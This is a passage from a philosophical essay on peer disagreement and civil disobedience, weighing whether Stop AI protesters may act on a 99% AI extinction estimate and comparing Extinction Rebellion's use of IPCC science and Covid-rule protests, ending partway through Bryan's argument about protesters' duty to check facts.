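In *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, Christensen (2014) gives the rule that you should assess the other side's credentials without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed question. Suppose you think Kirsten played best at a school music contest, and the man in the next seat, who turns out to be Aksel's father, prefers Aksel. You may discount his opinion because parents overrate their children, whoever played best, but not because Kirsten was obviously better. By the same rule, a protester may cite the experts' salaries as a reason to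 discount their views, but may not argue that they must be incompetent because they can't see that AI will kill everyone.

Christensen warns that people are too quick to use even the permitted kind of argument. He imagines a liberal who dismisses conservative economists as self-interested, and a conservative who dismisses liberal ones as products of a biased university. Both arguments rely on ordinary psychology, and each person is likely to overrate their own because it lets them keep their existing views. The argument from salaries deserves the same suspicion. It fits employees of AI companies but hardly applies to the superforecasters, whose estimates were lower still. Activists have biases too, because a belief is painful to give up for someone who has gone to jail for it.

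A protester who discounts the experts' 5% because nobody is qualified to forecast extinction has to discount her own 99% as well. Christensen similarly argues that when philosophers go on disagreeing for decades, their methods can't be very reliable, and each of them has to admit that this applies to their own use of those methods.

Conciliationism does allow exceptions. Christensen thinks you have to revise your belief only if you have strong independent reason to trust the people who disagree with you. He therefore feels no pressure to defer to people who reject evolution on the authority of scripture, because he and they share too little common ground. Elga reaches a similar result for two friends on opposite sides of the abortion debate, who disagree about so many related questions that neither regards the other as a peer. Replying to Feldman in *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic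 Rationality*, Holley (2013) likewise objects to treating people who lack shared background assumptions like people who merely weigh the same evidence differently.

This loophole would let protesters ignore nearly everyone if they think that safe AI is impossible, that the companies lie and that mainstream researchers have misunderstood their own subject. But it would let creationists ignore palaeontologists just as easily.

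Stop AI can't easily use it anyway, because many of its critics share its fears. If Elga is right, the people most likely to be your peers on a disputed question are those who agree with you about related ones. One commenter, who admired Stop AI for acting, warned that even supporters of PauseAI, a group that wants AI development paused, would have to distance themselves from the 99% claim. Christiano is worried too. Chivers reports that in September 2026 he warned that "most people could die" and joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risk. Remmelt could reasonably claim to know something that most surveyed researchers don't, since they have probably never seen his argument, but he can't claim that about the commenters who read it and explained where they thought it failed.

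### Averaging 99% and 5%

Two people can split the difference only if they are estimating the same thing. Feldman notes that people who argue about whether John went to the bank may not disagree at all, if one of them means a riverbank. People who quote P(doom) with different definitions or deadlines may not disagree either, since a 99% risk over thousands of years is compatible with a 5% risk this century.

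Suppose two peers estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. One says 99% and the other says 5%. The obvious way to give them equal weight is to average the two estimates, which gives 52%.

Another way is to average the logarithms of the odds. A probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 in favour, and 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Averaging the logarithms amounts to multiplying the odds together and taking the square root:

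√(99 × 1/19) ≈ 2.28

Odds of 2.28 to 1 are a probability of about 70%. With more peers the results come closer together:

| Who disagrees with the person at 99% | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| One peer at 5% | 52% | 70% |
| Nine peers at 5% | 14% | 10% |

The methods differ because a simple average is almost the same whether someone is very confident or extremely confident. If the first person had said 99.9999%, the simple average with one peer would hardly change, but the log-odds average would rise from 70% to 99.6%. That is the right result if the extra confidence reflects extra evidence, but if it is only bravado, log-odds averaging gives a reckless person more influence than a careful one.

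The same thing happens at the low end of the scale, where it helps the sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together a concerned group, which put the risk at 20%, and a sceptical group, which put it at 0.12%. The simple average of those estimates is about 10%, and the log-odds average is 1.7%. A campaigner could call 10% the midpoint of expert opinion, and a critic could say the same of 1.7%.

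Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, argues that Elga's equal weight view doesn't commute with updating on other evidence, so the order of the two steps can change the answer. Suppose the peers at 99% and 5% both learn of a successful safety test, a result four times as likely if no catastrophe is coming. With simple averaging, they get 21% if they average first and then update, but 49% if they update first and then average. Their initial opinions and the evidence are the same both times, so only the order can explain the gap. Averaging log-odds gives 36% in either order, which is a good reason to prefer it when people have strong evidence for their extreme estimates.

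The number of independent peers matters even more than the choice of formula. Kelly's mathematician makes sure her colleagues don't influence one another. AI researchers read the same papers and often work for the same few companies, so nine who put the risk at 5% may amount to only two or three independent opinions. A protester can therefore fairly argue that the answer should be well above 14%. But even with a single peer at 5%, both methods put the estimate far below 99%.

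### What it takes to be 99% sure

A person is calibrated if things happen as often as their credences imply, so about one in a hundred of the claims they give 99% turns out false. For extinction, people can only check how they have done on comparable questions. Someone who says 99% based on a long argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet should be able to make a hundred such arguments and expect to be wrong about once. Few people who have tried to forecast technology would expect to do that well.

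There is a simple way to see how much confidence the number requires. Let *s* be the probability that Remmelt's argument is sound, and suppose that if it isn't sound the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.05

For this to reach 99%, *s* has to be about 0.99 too. The argument has at least five steps, several of them contested. Someone who gives each of five independent steps a 95% chance of being right should give the whole argument only a 77% chance. The steps aren't fully independent, and some may not be needed, but a person would still have to be remarkably sure of all the essential ones. On the other hand, a reader who gives the argument only a one in five chance of being sound should still put the risk at 24%.

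In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) derived starting probabilities for AGI-caused extinction by 2070 from things people have compared to superhuman AI, such as human intelligence and corporations. They ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how he combined and interpreted the comparisons. Even starting from one in six, reaching 99% requires evidence that is nearly 500 times as likely to appear if extinction is coming as if it isn't. Starting from 5%, the evidence must be almost 1,900 times as likely. An argument that many sympathetic readers reject is not evidence that strong, though an AGI that had escaped control and begun killing people might be.

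### Does the number matter?

A protester might think this disagreement doesn't matter, since 5% is already terrifying. The expected benefit of a protest, as before, is the reduction in risk multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that a permanent halt to AGI would remove the risk entirely, as Stop AI believes, and that a blockade raises the chance of a halt by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, someone who puts the risk at 5% should expect the blockade to save 400 lives, and someone who puts it at 99% should expect it to save 7,920. The second figure is about 20 times the first, but both far outweigh the harm of a locked door. Raising the estimate from 5% to 99% would change the decision only if the harm fell between the two expected benefits.

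The factor of 20 also depends on assuming that the protest removes the same fraction of the risk in both cases. A safety campaign might instead halve the odds of catastrophe. That would bring the risk down from 99% to 98%, or from 5% to 2.6%, so the campaign would do more good if the lower estimate were right. If there are many separate routes to disaster, closing one makes little difference.

Whether a protest helps at all matters much more. Suppose the blockade has a 45% chance of raising the probability of a halt by one in a million and a 55% chance of lowering it by the same amount. The person who puts the risk of extinction at 5% should then expect the blockade to cause 40 deaths, and the person who puts it at 99% should expect 792. A higher estimate increases the expected harm from a blockade that backfires as much as the expected benefit from one that works. The people most afraid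 of AI therefore have the most reason to find out whether blockades backfire.

Commenters on the Stop AI post worried about this. One thought the press release would discredit the wider AI safety movement, and another thought barricades made the cause look "low-status" and uninformed. A defender replied that people can dislike a protester's methods and still come to support the cause, and that unpopular tactics attract the committed recruits a movement needs. Remmelt preferred to rely on tactics that had worked for other movements rather than on "fragile cost-effectiveness estimates". That is sensible up to a point, but those successes are evidence about AI only if the cases are similar. Someone who distrusts fragile estimates also has reason to distrust the 99 percent figure.

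His best argument, which doesn't rely on the 99% figure, is that nobody should build AGI unless someone can show that the long-term risk is below some tiny threshold. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, and they would be angrier still if someone put their children on it without asking. The 99% figure therefore looks like a tactical mistake, because it invites an argument about the group's weakest claim when a far more modest one would do. The modest claim is a strong case for demanding a halt, but a blockade still has to make that halt more likely.

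High stakes may not be enough to justify a blockade that has only a minute chance of success. Philosophers call an extreme version of the argument that they are enough Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to do vast harm unless you hand over your wallet, and even a minuscule chance of that harm seems to oblige you to pay. Freitas Groff concludes that AGI risk is not a case of this kind, because the comparisons give an ordinary reason for concern. That seems right about the risk, but it doesn't follow for a single blockade, which may change the risk by one in a billion or not at all.

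Acting on a small chance can be worthwhile, as it can be for a voter who is very unlikely to decide an election. But a voter knows that a vote for a candidate helps that candidate, while a protester doesn't know whether a blockade will lower the risk from AI or raise it. Without some limit, the reasoning would also justify almost anything. Suppose the future could contain ten thousand trillion people. A one in a trillion chance of saving them all is worth ten thousand lives in expectation, which would seem to excuse arson or worse. An AI enthusiast could use the same calculation to justify sabotaging the protesters, since there is surely at least a one in a trillion chance that AGI will save humanity from some other disaster. Because the calculation can be used to justify opposite actions, it is no guide to what either side should do.

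### Believing it and acting on it

In a 2007 paper, Christensen describes two doctors who have examined the same patient and read the same literature. One gives the first of two possible diagnoses a 65% probability and the second 35%, while her colleague has the figures the other way round. The treatment for the first diagnosis is excruciatingly painful. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to order it while admitting that the evidence supports her colleague's opinion just as well as her own. She has to find some fault in her colleague's reasoning or move towards her colleague's view.

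The doctor could still argue for her diagnosis at a case conference. Feldman thinks people can go on defending views they aren't justified in believing, because the search for truth may go best when people argue for what seems true to them. Christensen similarly says that philosophers may make more progress if some of them are more confident than they should be. He adds that little depends on whether philosophers are right, and he warns against "bold actions based on mistaken confidence" in politics. So Remmelt can publish his argument, look for people to formalise it and stand on the sidewalk with a sign that reads 99%, but he has much less right to make other people bear the consequences if he is wrong.

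An activist will reply that staying on the sidewalk also puts people at risk. A doctor who waits for agreement while a patient is dying has made a choice too. OpenAI doesn't wait for agreement either. It keeps building AGI based on its own disputed belief that it can do so safely, and if it is wrong, everyone will be harmed. Anyone who thinks people shouldn't impose serious risks on others because of a disputed belief should object to OpenAI at least as strongly as to the person blocking its door.

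This reply is right about OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the protester may act on 99%. Any restraint on the company also applies to its opponents. It is more defensible to argue from your own estimate but act on one that also gives weight to the estimates of other informed people. For someone in the nine-peer example, that would be between 10% and 14%, and perhaps lower if almost nobody else who shares the fear is willing to take the same step. At 10% the expected loss is still 800 million lives, so the protester has strong reason to keep demanding a halt. But she can't tell the employees she locks out that they will almost certainly die unless she does so, and she still owes them some evidence that locking them out will help.

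## Extinction Rebellion and the climate science it cited

Stop AI has to explain why most of the experts surveyed are wrong about the chance of catastrophe. Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement that began in Britain in 2018, seemed to have the experts on its side. On October 31 of that year, more than 1,000 people blocked Parliament Square in London as the group declared a rebellion against the British government. Common Dreams (2018) reported that police arrested 15 of them. Three weeks earlier, the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, had published an alarming report on global warming that the protesters could cite.

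Anyone who thinks AI activists lack a scientific case can point to climate protest as an obvious contrast. Whether the contrast is fair depends on how much of what Extinction Rebellion said was in the science it cited.

### How the IPCC reaches a finding

The IPCC recruits scientists to assess published studies and does no research of its own. Governments and outside experts review the scientists' drafts. According to the World Resources Institute (WRI, 2023), 234 scientists worked on the physics of climate change for the latest full assessment, which the IPCC completed in 2023, while 270 worked on its impacts and 278 on ways to limit it. They produced nearly 8,000 pages.

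Few ministers will read 8,000 pages, so each report has a short summary, which government delegates approve line by line. Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* describes a two-week approval session with more than 150 hours of meetings. Delegates argue about the wording, and the scientists tell them which wordings the evidence supports. Saudi Arabia and the Marshall Islands both have to accept the text, which makes it hard for any government to dismiss the findings later.

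The IPCC grades its findings on two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Likelihood terms stand for probabilities, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The summary of the IPCC's *Special Report* on 1.5°C of warming (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018) used both scales in one sentence. It stated with high confidence that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. This means the evidence for that range was good, but there was up to a one in three chance that the true date would fall outside it.

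### What the 2018 report said

By then, human activity had warmed the planet by about 1°C since pre-industrial times. In scenarios that kept warming to roughly 1.5°C, global net carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around 2050, meaning that people removed as much from the air as they added. In scenarios that kept warming below 2°C, emissions fell more slowly, typically 25% by 2030, and reached net zero around 2070.

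Coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C of warming and by more than 99% at 2°C. The IPCC had medium confidence that holding warming to 1.5°C, rather than 2°C, could reduce the number of people both exposed to climate risks and susceptible to poverty by up to several hundred million by 2050. It had high confidence that poor and vulnerable people, and farming and coastal communities, would suffer disproportionately.

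The summary said that warming of 1.5°C to 2°C could destabilise the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, which might raise the sea by several metres, but over hundreds to thousands of years. This was the closest it came to describing a tipping point. Otherwise the risks rose with each fraction of a degree. The summary named no temperature at which civilisation would end and gave no probability of human extinction.

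The science has become firmer since then. The IPCC's 2023 assessment stated that human activities have "unequivocally" caused global warming, which averaged 1.1°C in the decade to 2020. The world will reach 1.5°C as soon as the early 2030s, according to *IPCC 6th Assessment Cycle Synthesis Report*, a reading of that assessment by the French policy institute IDDRI. Governments have not agreed when the next assessment will appear. They have considered four timetables, with final reports due between September 2028 and July 2029 (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, 2026). They put off the choice again at the IPCC's resumed session in December (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

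### "The science is clear"

The protesters in Parliament Square claimed that the evidence supported their beliefs, not only that they were sincere. The published text, Extinction Rebellion's *Declaration of Rebellion* (2019), states that "the science is clear" and bases the duty to act partly on "the weight of scientific evidence". The movement's first demand was that the government tell the truth about the climate. Wynd Kaufmyn asked the public to imagine believing what she believed, whereas Extinction Rebellion said that anyone who looked at the evidence would share its beliefs. It was therefore appealing to the evidence-relative standard, so it is fair to check the evidence.

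Much of the climate science that Extinction Rebellion cited holds up. Human activity had warmed the planet, emissions were still rising, and governments were not cutting them fast enough to meet the goals they had set in Paris in 2015. But the movement also made much stronger claims without saying that they went beyond these findings. On the day of the launch, Molly Scott Cato, a Green member of the European Parliament, cited the new IPCC report and a survey of wildlife loss, and wrote that "our survival as a species is at risk". Extinction Rebellion's early web page *Fight for Life* correctly put the warming so far at just over 1°C, then predicted "the inevitable breakdown of society". A reader who trusted the warming figure had no way to tell that the IPCC hadn't made that prediction.

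The movement also demanded that Britain cut its greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2025. In the IPCC's scenarios, the whole world reached net zero carbon dioxide about 25 years later. Activists could argue that a rich country with a long history of burning coal should go first, which is a reasonable view about fairness but not an IPCC finding. Even sympathetic analysts thought the date impossible. Extinction Rebellion still demands net zero but no longer gives a year.

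### Twelve years

In 2019 many protesters were saying that the IPCC had given the world 12 years before an irreversible slide into climate chaos. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and one of the lead authors of the IPCC's 2018 report, had spent several days explaining to government delegates what the evidence allowed them to say about how close the world was to 1.5°C of warming. In *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*, Allen (2019) objected to the slogan and argued that both of its possible meanings were misleading.

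If the claim is that disaster will arrive in 2030, the report contains no such prediction. Allen's best estimate was that warming would reach 1.5°C around 2040. He allowed that it might already be 1.2°C and rising by a quarter of a degree per decade, in which case it would reach 1.5°C around 2030. But he argued that most of the teenagers then on strike from school would not experience another quarter of a degree as Armageddon, and he wondered what they would think of the warnings in 2030.

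The 12-year deadline understates the urgency if it is taken to mean that there are 12 years in which to act. Emissions had to fall by about half by 2030 to give a reasonable chance of staying below 1.5°C, so the cuts had to start immediately. Further cuts would still be worthwhile if the target were missed, because every half a degree matters.

Campaigners could have drawn a defensible slogan from the report. Allen and colleagues estimated that the world could emit another 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep a two in three chance of staying below 1.5°C. At 42 billion tonnes a year, that budget would last ten years. The slogan would still have needed a caveat, because uncertainty about how the climate responds to carbon dioxide could change the budget by 400 billion tonnes in either direction.

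Later evidence supports the date better than the slogan. The IPCC later estimated that warming would reach 1.5°C in the early 2030s, which is closer to 2030 than to Allen's 2040. But reaching 1.5°C is not the same as triggering an irreversible slide.

The difference matters for lawbreaking because protesters rely on a deadline to argue that elections are too slow. Allen instead argues for urgency on the grounds that each year without cuts adds about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that today's teenagers may have to remove from the air. At £200 a tonne, that would cost £8 trillion. On this account, delay is always expensive and it is never too late to act. He thinks climate change is "not so much an emergency as a festering injustice", and compares it to slavery, which campaigners ended without making up a number of slaves that would be tolerable. An injustice is much closer than a forecast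 of collapse to the grounds on which Rawls would allow civil disobedience.

### Six billion deaths

In August 2019 Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, spoke on the BBC interview programme HARDtalk of "the slaughter, death and starvation of six billion people this century" and added that this was what the science predicted. The transcript, BBC World News' *Roger Hallam* (2019), shows that the number came from his remark a few minutes earlier that there "could be only a billion people left" by the time today's teenagers were old, which would mean six billion deaths. Hallam had first described these deaths as a possibility and then said that science predicted them.

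The IPCC's 2018 summary gives no estimate of deaths close to six billion. It projects smaller losses in maize, rice and wheat yields at 1.5°C of warming than at 2°C. Six billion deaths between 2019 and 2100 would average about 74 million a year, which is more people than now die each year from all causes.

Four scientists assessed the claim in *Prediction by Extinction Rebellion's Roger Hallam*, published by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback. Amber Kerr, who studies agriculture, found it hard to see how even the worst scenarios for food could kill more than tens of millions of people, or at most the low hundreds of millions. Patrick Brown explained that crop forecasts are often misread. A projected 10% fall in yields usually means 10% below what they would have been without climate change, not 10% below today's. Better technology had raised yields by 100–200% while the planet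 warmed. Ken Caldeira knew of no good peer-reviewed analysis that gave a substantial probability to six billion people starving.

Peter Kalmus disagreed with the other three. He accepted that science doesn't predict six billion deaths but didn't see how anyone could confidently rule them out, because climate change might help cause a nuclear war. He thought listeners might reasonably take the number as an illustration of the worst case.

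This is the best defence available to Hallam, but it doesn't defend what he said. Saying that science can't exclude an outcome is very different from saying that science predicts it, and a listener deciding whether to lie down in a road could reasonably act on the second claim but not the first. Hallam also presented the number as science, not as an illustration. When the interviewer called his message bleak, he compared himself to a doctor who has found cancer on an X-ray: "that's not a message, it's the science".

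Hallam has since done the same with a different number. He now says that the British insurance sector found that 3°C of warming could kill four billion people, and he has co-founded a campaign called 4 Billion Dead. climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026), by the climate scientist David Armstrong McKay, traces the figure to a table in a report by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter. The table shows how a dashboard of climate risks might look, and is labelled illustrative and "not a prediction or central scenario". One of the report's authors confirmed that the death figures were not based on any specific scientific analysis.

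Armstrong McKay accepts that this could be an honest mistake, because newspapers reported the numbers as estimates. He also insists that the real picture is bad, citing estimates that climate change will contribute to around 250,000 deaths a year in the coming decades, and he agrees that nobody can rule out a catastrophe. It was hardly unreasonable to believe a newspaper's figure of four billion deaths, but someone who names a civil disobedience campaign after that figure has less excuse for not reading the table.

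### A paper on the collapse of society

Jem Bendell, a professor at the University of Cumbria who works on sustainability and management, made a longer argument for despair in *Deep Adaptation* (2018). He told readers to expect "inevitable near-term societal collapse" because of climate change. Reviewers for a management journal asked for major changes, including to language that might dishearten readers. Bendell thought the changes impossible or inappropriate and released the paper himself. People downloaded it more than half a million times in the following year. He contributed a chapter to Extinction Rebellion's handbook and spoke at the launch of its international rebellion in April 2019, though he says he was never a spokesperson for the movement.

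Some of Bendell's sharpest critics were activists. In *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (2020), Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt, who wrote as scientifically trained members of Extinction Rebellion and other climate movements, argued that his case for inevitable collapse rested on two feedbacks, melting sea ice and methane, and that he had exaggerated both.

Bendell's claims about Arctic sea ice had relied on one scientist, Peter Wadhams, who expected an ice-free summer within a few years and thought it would add 50% to the warming from human carbon dioxide. Nicholas and colleagues cite a research estimate of about 0.15°C of extra warming. Wadhams had predicted ice-free summers by 2018, but they did not occur. The IPCC expected one ice-free summer a century at 1.5°C of warming and at least one a decade at 2°C.

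Nicholas and colleagues put methane emissions from Arctic permafrost and undersea deposits at 2–10 million tonnes a year, compared with around 100 million from fossil fuels. In its 2018 summary, the IPCC warned that thawing permafrost and methane from wetlands could use up to 100 billion tonnes of the remaining carbon budget this century. That equals less than two and a half years of human emissions at the 2018 rate.

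Bendell replied in openDemocracy's *To criticise Deep Adaptation, start here* that the critique contained 26 misrepresentations. He denied having claimed that large amounts of methane were already escaping from the Arctic sea floor, and pointed out that he had called for more ambitious cuts in emissions. The IPCC has since moved closer to the projection cited in his paper that the world would reach 1.5°C of warming around 2030.

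Both sides agree that climate science alone can't show whether a society will collapse, since that depends on politics, trade and how people treat one another in a crisis. Bendell quotes the climatologist Wolfgang Knorr, who thinks that climate scientists have only a superficial understanding of how vulnerable modern society is. If so, nobody can know whether society will cope. In the 2020 revision of his paper, Bendell concedes that it "does not prove the inevitability of such collapse", and in his reply he calls collapse "debatable but plausible". That position is sensible, and much weaker than the claim that collapse is inevitable.

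Inevitability is also an odd premise for a protest movement. If collapse is certain whatever anyone does, a blockade can't make it less likely. Bendell can answer that people might still make collapse less terrible, but that is a better reason to store food and get to know the neighbours than to block a bridge.

Nicholas and colleagues thought the false certainty was harming the movement. They still held that the crisis was dire enough to justify "mass sustained nonviolent disruption" without any claim that collapse was inevitable. Similarly, Remmelt's best argument against building AGI didn't depend on Stop AI's 99% figure.

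### Is the IPCC too cautious?

Activists whose claims go beyond the IPCC's often say that it understates the danger, and there is some support for this. Bendell cites a 2012 paper by Brysse and colleagues, who found that climate scientists tend towards moderation, which may have led the IPCC to underestimate sea level rise and the decay of ice sheets. Bendell's critics accept this point. Kalmus also thinks that models have tended to underestimate how fast ice sheets melt.

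The procedure gives some reason to expect caution, because a sentence that every government must approve is unlikely to be the most frightening one the evidence would support. A "likely" range can also leave out as much as a third of the probability, including the worst outcomes, which someone deciding how much to fear a catastrophe needs to know about. A 1% chance of six billion deaths, for example, would amount to 60 million expected deaths, but a summary of the likely outcomes would omit it.

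However, the IPCC has not been equally cautious about everything, and a protester has better grounds for distrusting it about ice than about temperature. Nicholas and colleagues cite a review of 15 climate models used since 1970, which found that the models did not systematically overestimate or underestimate warming. Temperatures have risen slightly faster than the average of the IPCC's model runs, but well within the expected range.

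People can also know that an estimate is too low without knowing how far to raise it. Nobody has derived the 1% in the last example from evidence, and it could be far too high. A protester who thinks the IPCC has underestimated sea level rise can reasonably expect a larger rise than the summary projects. To predict six billion deaths, she needs evidence about food, war and government that the IPCC's caution about ice doesn't provide. AI activists face the same problem when they argue that forecasters who underestimated AI's progress must also have underestimated its danger.

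### What scientists who support disobedience add

More than a thousand scientists have explicitly supported peaceful civil disobedience over the climate, according to Nicholas and colleagues, and some have testified as expert witnesses for arrested activists. Stuart Capstick and colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* in 2022 that civil disobedience by scientists helps to press for urgent action.

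Stop AI would welcome support on this scale. It shows that many people who are used to weighing evidence think the situation is bad enough to justify breaking the law. It also counts against Bendell's suggestion that scientists are too invested in respectable institutions to speak plainly.

But the scientists who endorsed Extinction Rebellion are experts on only part of the question. Anyone with a master's degree in a scientific field could sign a 2019 declaration of support, including people who had never studied the climate. Even a specialist in ice sheets probably knows no more than anyone else about whether blocking a bridge changes how people vote. The endorsements are good evidence that the danger is serious, but much weaker evidence that disruption reduces it.

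### Rupert Read on the right to disobey

Rupert Read, a philosopher, helped launch Extinction Rebellion and was one of its strategists and spokespeople. In *Emergency action*, he argues that the right to break the law over climate change is "basically settled". He writes that philosophers widely accept that people may disobey in the face of a deep wrong when conventional methods have failed or are unavailable. Climate change, he says, is a huge and urgent injustice that threatens civilisation. He adds that conventional methods have been tried for decades without success, and that the future generations who will suffer most can't vote.

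The general principle is popular among philosophers, and Rawls accepted a version of it. It is harder to apply to climate change, because Read describes the danger as a threat to the survival of civilisation, and the IPCC's findings don't go that far. Rawls would also have been wary of any case that depended on a forecast. But Read's argument works without the claim about civilisation. The IPCC has high confidence that the poor and vulnerable will bear a disproportionate share of the harm, and the people who gain most from burning fossil fuels mostly won't be the ones who go hungry. If that is a serious injustice, and decades of lawful campaigning have failed to end it, the right to disobey doesn't depend on whether civilisation will collapse.

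Some of Read's former colleagues say that everyone has a duty to join a blockade. Read disagrees, saying that the duty is to do whatever is most effective, and by 2024 he thought that disruption in Britain had stopped working. Extinction Rebellion itself moved away from public disruption in December 2022, but Just Stop Oil, a smaller group, went on with it. In a 2023 YouGov poll that Read cites, only 17% of adults had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil. Among people aged 18 to 24, on whose behalf it claimed to act, 21% did. Ten times as many adults had a very unfavourable view of the group as a very favourable one.

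The poll shows that people disliked Just Stop Oil, but not that the group set back climate policy. Read himself credits Extinction Rebellion's protests of April 2019, which led to more than 1,000 arrests, with forcing a national conversation and getting the movement a meeting with the environment secretary. He thinks disruption won attention once, and that further disruption mainly annoyed people. That is plausible, but Read is an insider who has since co-founded a moderate alternative.

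His position also shows that having a right to do something doesn't make it a good idea. People have a right to vote for a hopeless candidate even though it can waste their vote, and a protester may have a right to sit in the road even if doing so makes things worse.

### Comparing climate and AI claim by claim

People who break the law over climate change or AI usually rely on several claims, and experts agree much more on some than on others.

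| Claim | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the danger | Near-complete agreement, which governments have endorsed | No agreement on whether advanced AI would escape human control |
| How large the harm will be | Wide agreement that it is serious and growing, with disputes about the worst cases | Estimates run from manageable problems to the death of everyone |
| Probability of human extinction | No figure from the IPCC, and little support for a high one | Survey medians of a few percent, with an enormous spread |
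| Whether disruption helps | Disputed, even among people who organised it | Disputed, even among people who share the fear |

Climate activists have their greatest advantage in the first row. Thermometers have recorded the warming, and physicists can explain it. Nobody has seen an AI system take permanent control of anything, so AI researchers have to argue about whether the mechanism exists.

On extinction, though, AI activists have more expert support than Extinction Rebellion did. The heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey was 5%. Caldeira couldn't find a credible analysis that gave a substantial chance of climate change starving six billion people, let alone causing extinction. The AI figures are opinions rather than the output of tested models, and climate scientists might also give some surprisingly high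 numbers if pollsters asked them for the probability of extinction. Still, someone who thinks Stop AI's claims about extinction are absurd should have judged Extinction Rebellion's more harshly.

Extinction Rebellion can make its case without its disputed claims, but Stop AI's case depends almost entirely on the risk of extinction. An Extinction Rebellion member who gives up the claims about extinction and the six billion deaths can still point to dying reefs, rising seas and hundreds of millions of poor people at greater risk. Those harms would be enough for Nicholas and colleagues, and probably for Read. A Stop AI member who gives up the risk of extinction can still object to fraud, job losses and much else, but these are reasons to regulate AI and hardly reasons to shut down work on AGI for good.

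Partial success is also worth more to a climate protester than to an AI protester. Every tonne of carbon dioxide not emitted does a little good, so a campaign that cut emissions by 1% would achieve something even if it never reached net zero. A blockade that delayed AGI by a month might achieve nothing, unless somebody used the month to make AGI safer.

Neither movement can cite the IPCC in support of its claim in the last row of the table. The scientists who established that carbon dioxide warms the planet did not establish that gluing oneself to a road reduces the warming. Read accepts all their findings but thinks that such protests no longer reduce it in Britain. People who say that Extinction Rebellion was backed by science and Stop AI isn't are usually comparing the climate movement's best-supported claim with the AI movement's weakest.

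## Protests against Covid rules, and the duty to check one's facts

Extinction Rebellion exaggerated a real danger, but some of the people who broke the law over Covid-19 between 2020 and 2022 denied there was any danger. According to Bryan, they believed that the pandemic was a hoax, that someone had started it on purpose, or that politicians and businesses were using it to control the public. Protesters in Europe and North America defied emergency limits on gatherings. In August 2021 some occupied the London headquarters of ITV News and Channel 4, and others refused to pay their taxes, wrongly thinking nobody could prosecute them.

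Many people who protested against Covid rules called it civil disobedience. At a protest in Bristol in November 2020, where police arrested 14 people, one protester carried a placard calling it "a sacred duty" when the state has become "lawless or corrupt". A Canadian campaigner who wouldn't give his vaccination details in a coffee shop compared himself to Rosa Parks.

If a government really had invented a disease to enslave its people, an illegal rally would be a restrained response. So by the belief-relative standard, protesters who sincerely believed this did nothing wrong. Bryan thinks some of them were nevertheless at fault, because they hadn't taken enough care to find out whether they were right.

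### Brownlee's test for a conviction

Kimberley Brownlee, who wrote the expert report for two Canadian climate activists, has a different way to deal with badly founded beliefs. In her book *Conscience and Conviction*, which Bryan discusses at length, she argues that society must respect people's capacity for deep moral conviction. Forcing people to obey the law instead of expressing such a conviction burdens them heavily, so they have a limited moral right to act on it. But the conviction has to be genuine, and Brownlee sets four conditions:

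- **Consistency.** The person's judgements, motives and conduct fit together. Someone who campaigns against blood sports and regularly goes fox hunting fails.
- **Universality.** The person judges other people in similar circumstances by the same standards.
- **Non-evasion.** The person doesn't dodge the costs of living by the conviction.
- **Dialogue.** The person is willing to defend the belief to others and to take their criticism seriously.

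Brownlee tests factual beliefs through her requirements of consistency and dialogue. To be consistent, a conviction must meet minimal standards of "intelligibility, internal coherence, and evidential satisfactoriness", though she doesn't say exactly how much evidence is enough. Dialogue requires more than reciting a defence, because people who have decided to ignore every reply aren't really communicating. The belief doesn't have to be correct, but if it falls below these standards, Brownlee doesn't count it as a conviction, and the person can't claim the respect that convictions deserve.

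Suppose a man thinks Covid is a hoax. He ignores every restriction, thinks everyone else should too, pays his fines and will argue about it with anyone. He seems to meet most of Brownlee's conditions. She can exclude him only if his evidence is too poor or he never listens to the people he argues with.

Bryan objects that excluding the man this way misdescribes what he is doing. On Brownlee's account, if the man has no conviction, his illegal rally isn't civil disobedience. Yet he thinks it is, and it fits most definitions of the term. It seems more natural to say that he is engaged in civil disobedience without justification.

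Bryan also thinks that Brownlee is too generous to people who pass her test. Brownlee gives them a moral right to disobey whatever the political system is like and whatever other interests are at stake, which makes political authority look fragile. Her test also focuses on the protester's state of mind, although a protest usually depends on claims about the world as well. People need not accept disagreement about whether a virus exists in the way they might accept disagreement about religion.

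The complaint about misdescription is convincing, but the one about generosity is less so. Brownlee distinguishes having a right to do something from being justified in doing it, and her expert report sets further conditions for justification. She also requires satisfactory evidence, which a person can't find by introspection. But she doesn't say how much work a protester has to do before acting, which is the question Bryan tries to answer.

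### Why protesters owe other people some checking

Philosophers who study political knowledge broadly agree that citizens should take some care over their beliefs when they vote or argue about politics, since their decisions affect everyone. Bryan argues that people who break the law have a stronger duty of the same kind. His argument has five steps:

1. Civil disobedience imposes costs on people who haven't agreed to bear them. In the autumn of 2021 the climate group Insulate Britain blocked roads for weeks, and policing the protests cost more than £4 million.
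2. When a legitimate government imposes costs, it can usually justify them by the authority of the institutions that chose them. Protesters can't do this, because they are acting outside those institutions.
3. They therefore have to justify the protest itself to the people who bear its costs. Those people don't have to agree in fact, but the justification must be one that nobody could reasonably reject.
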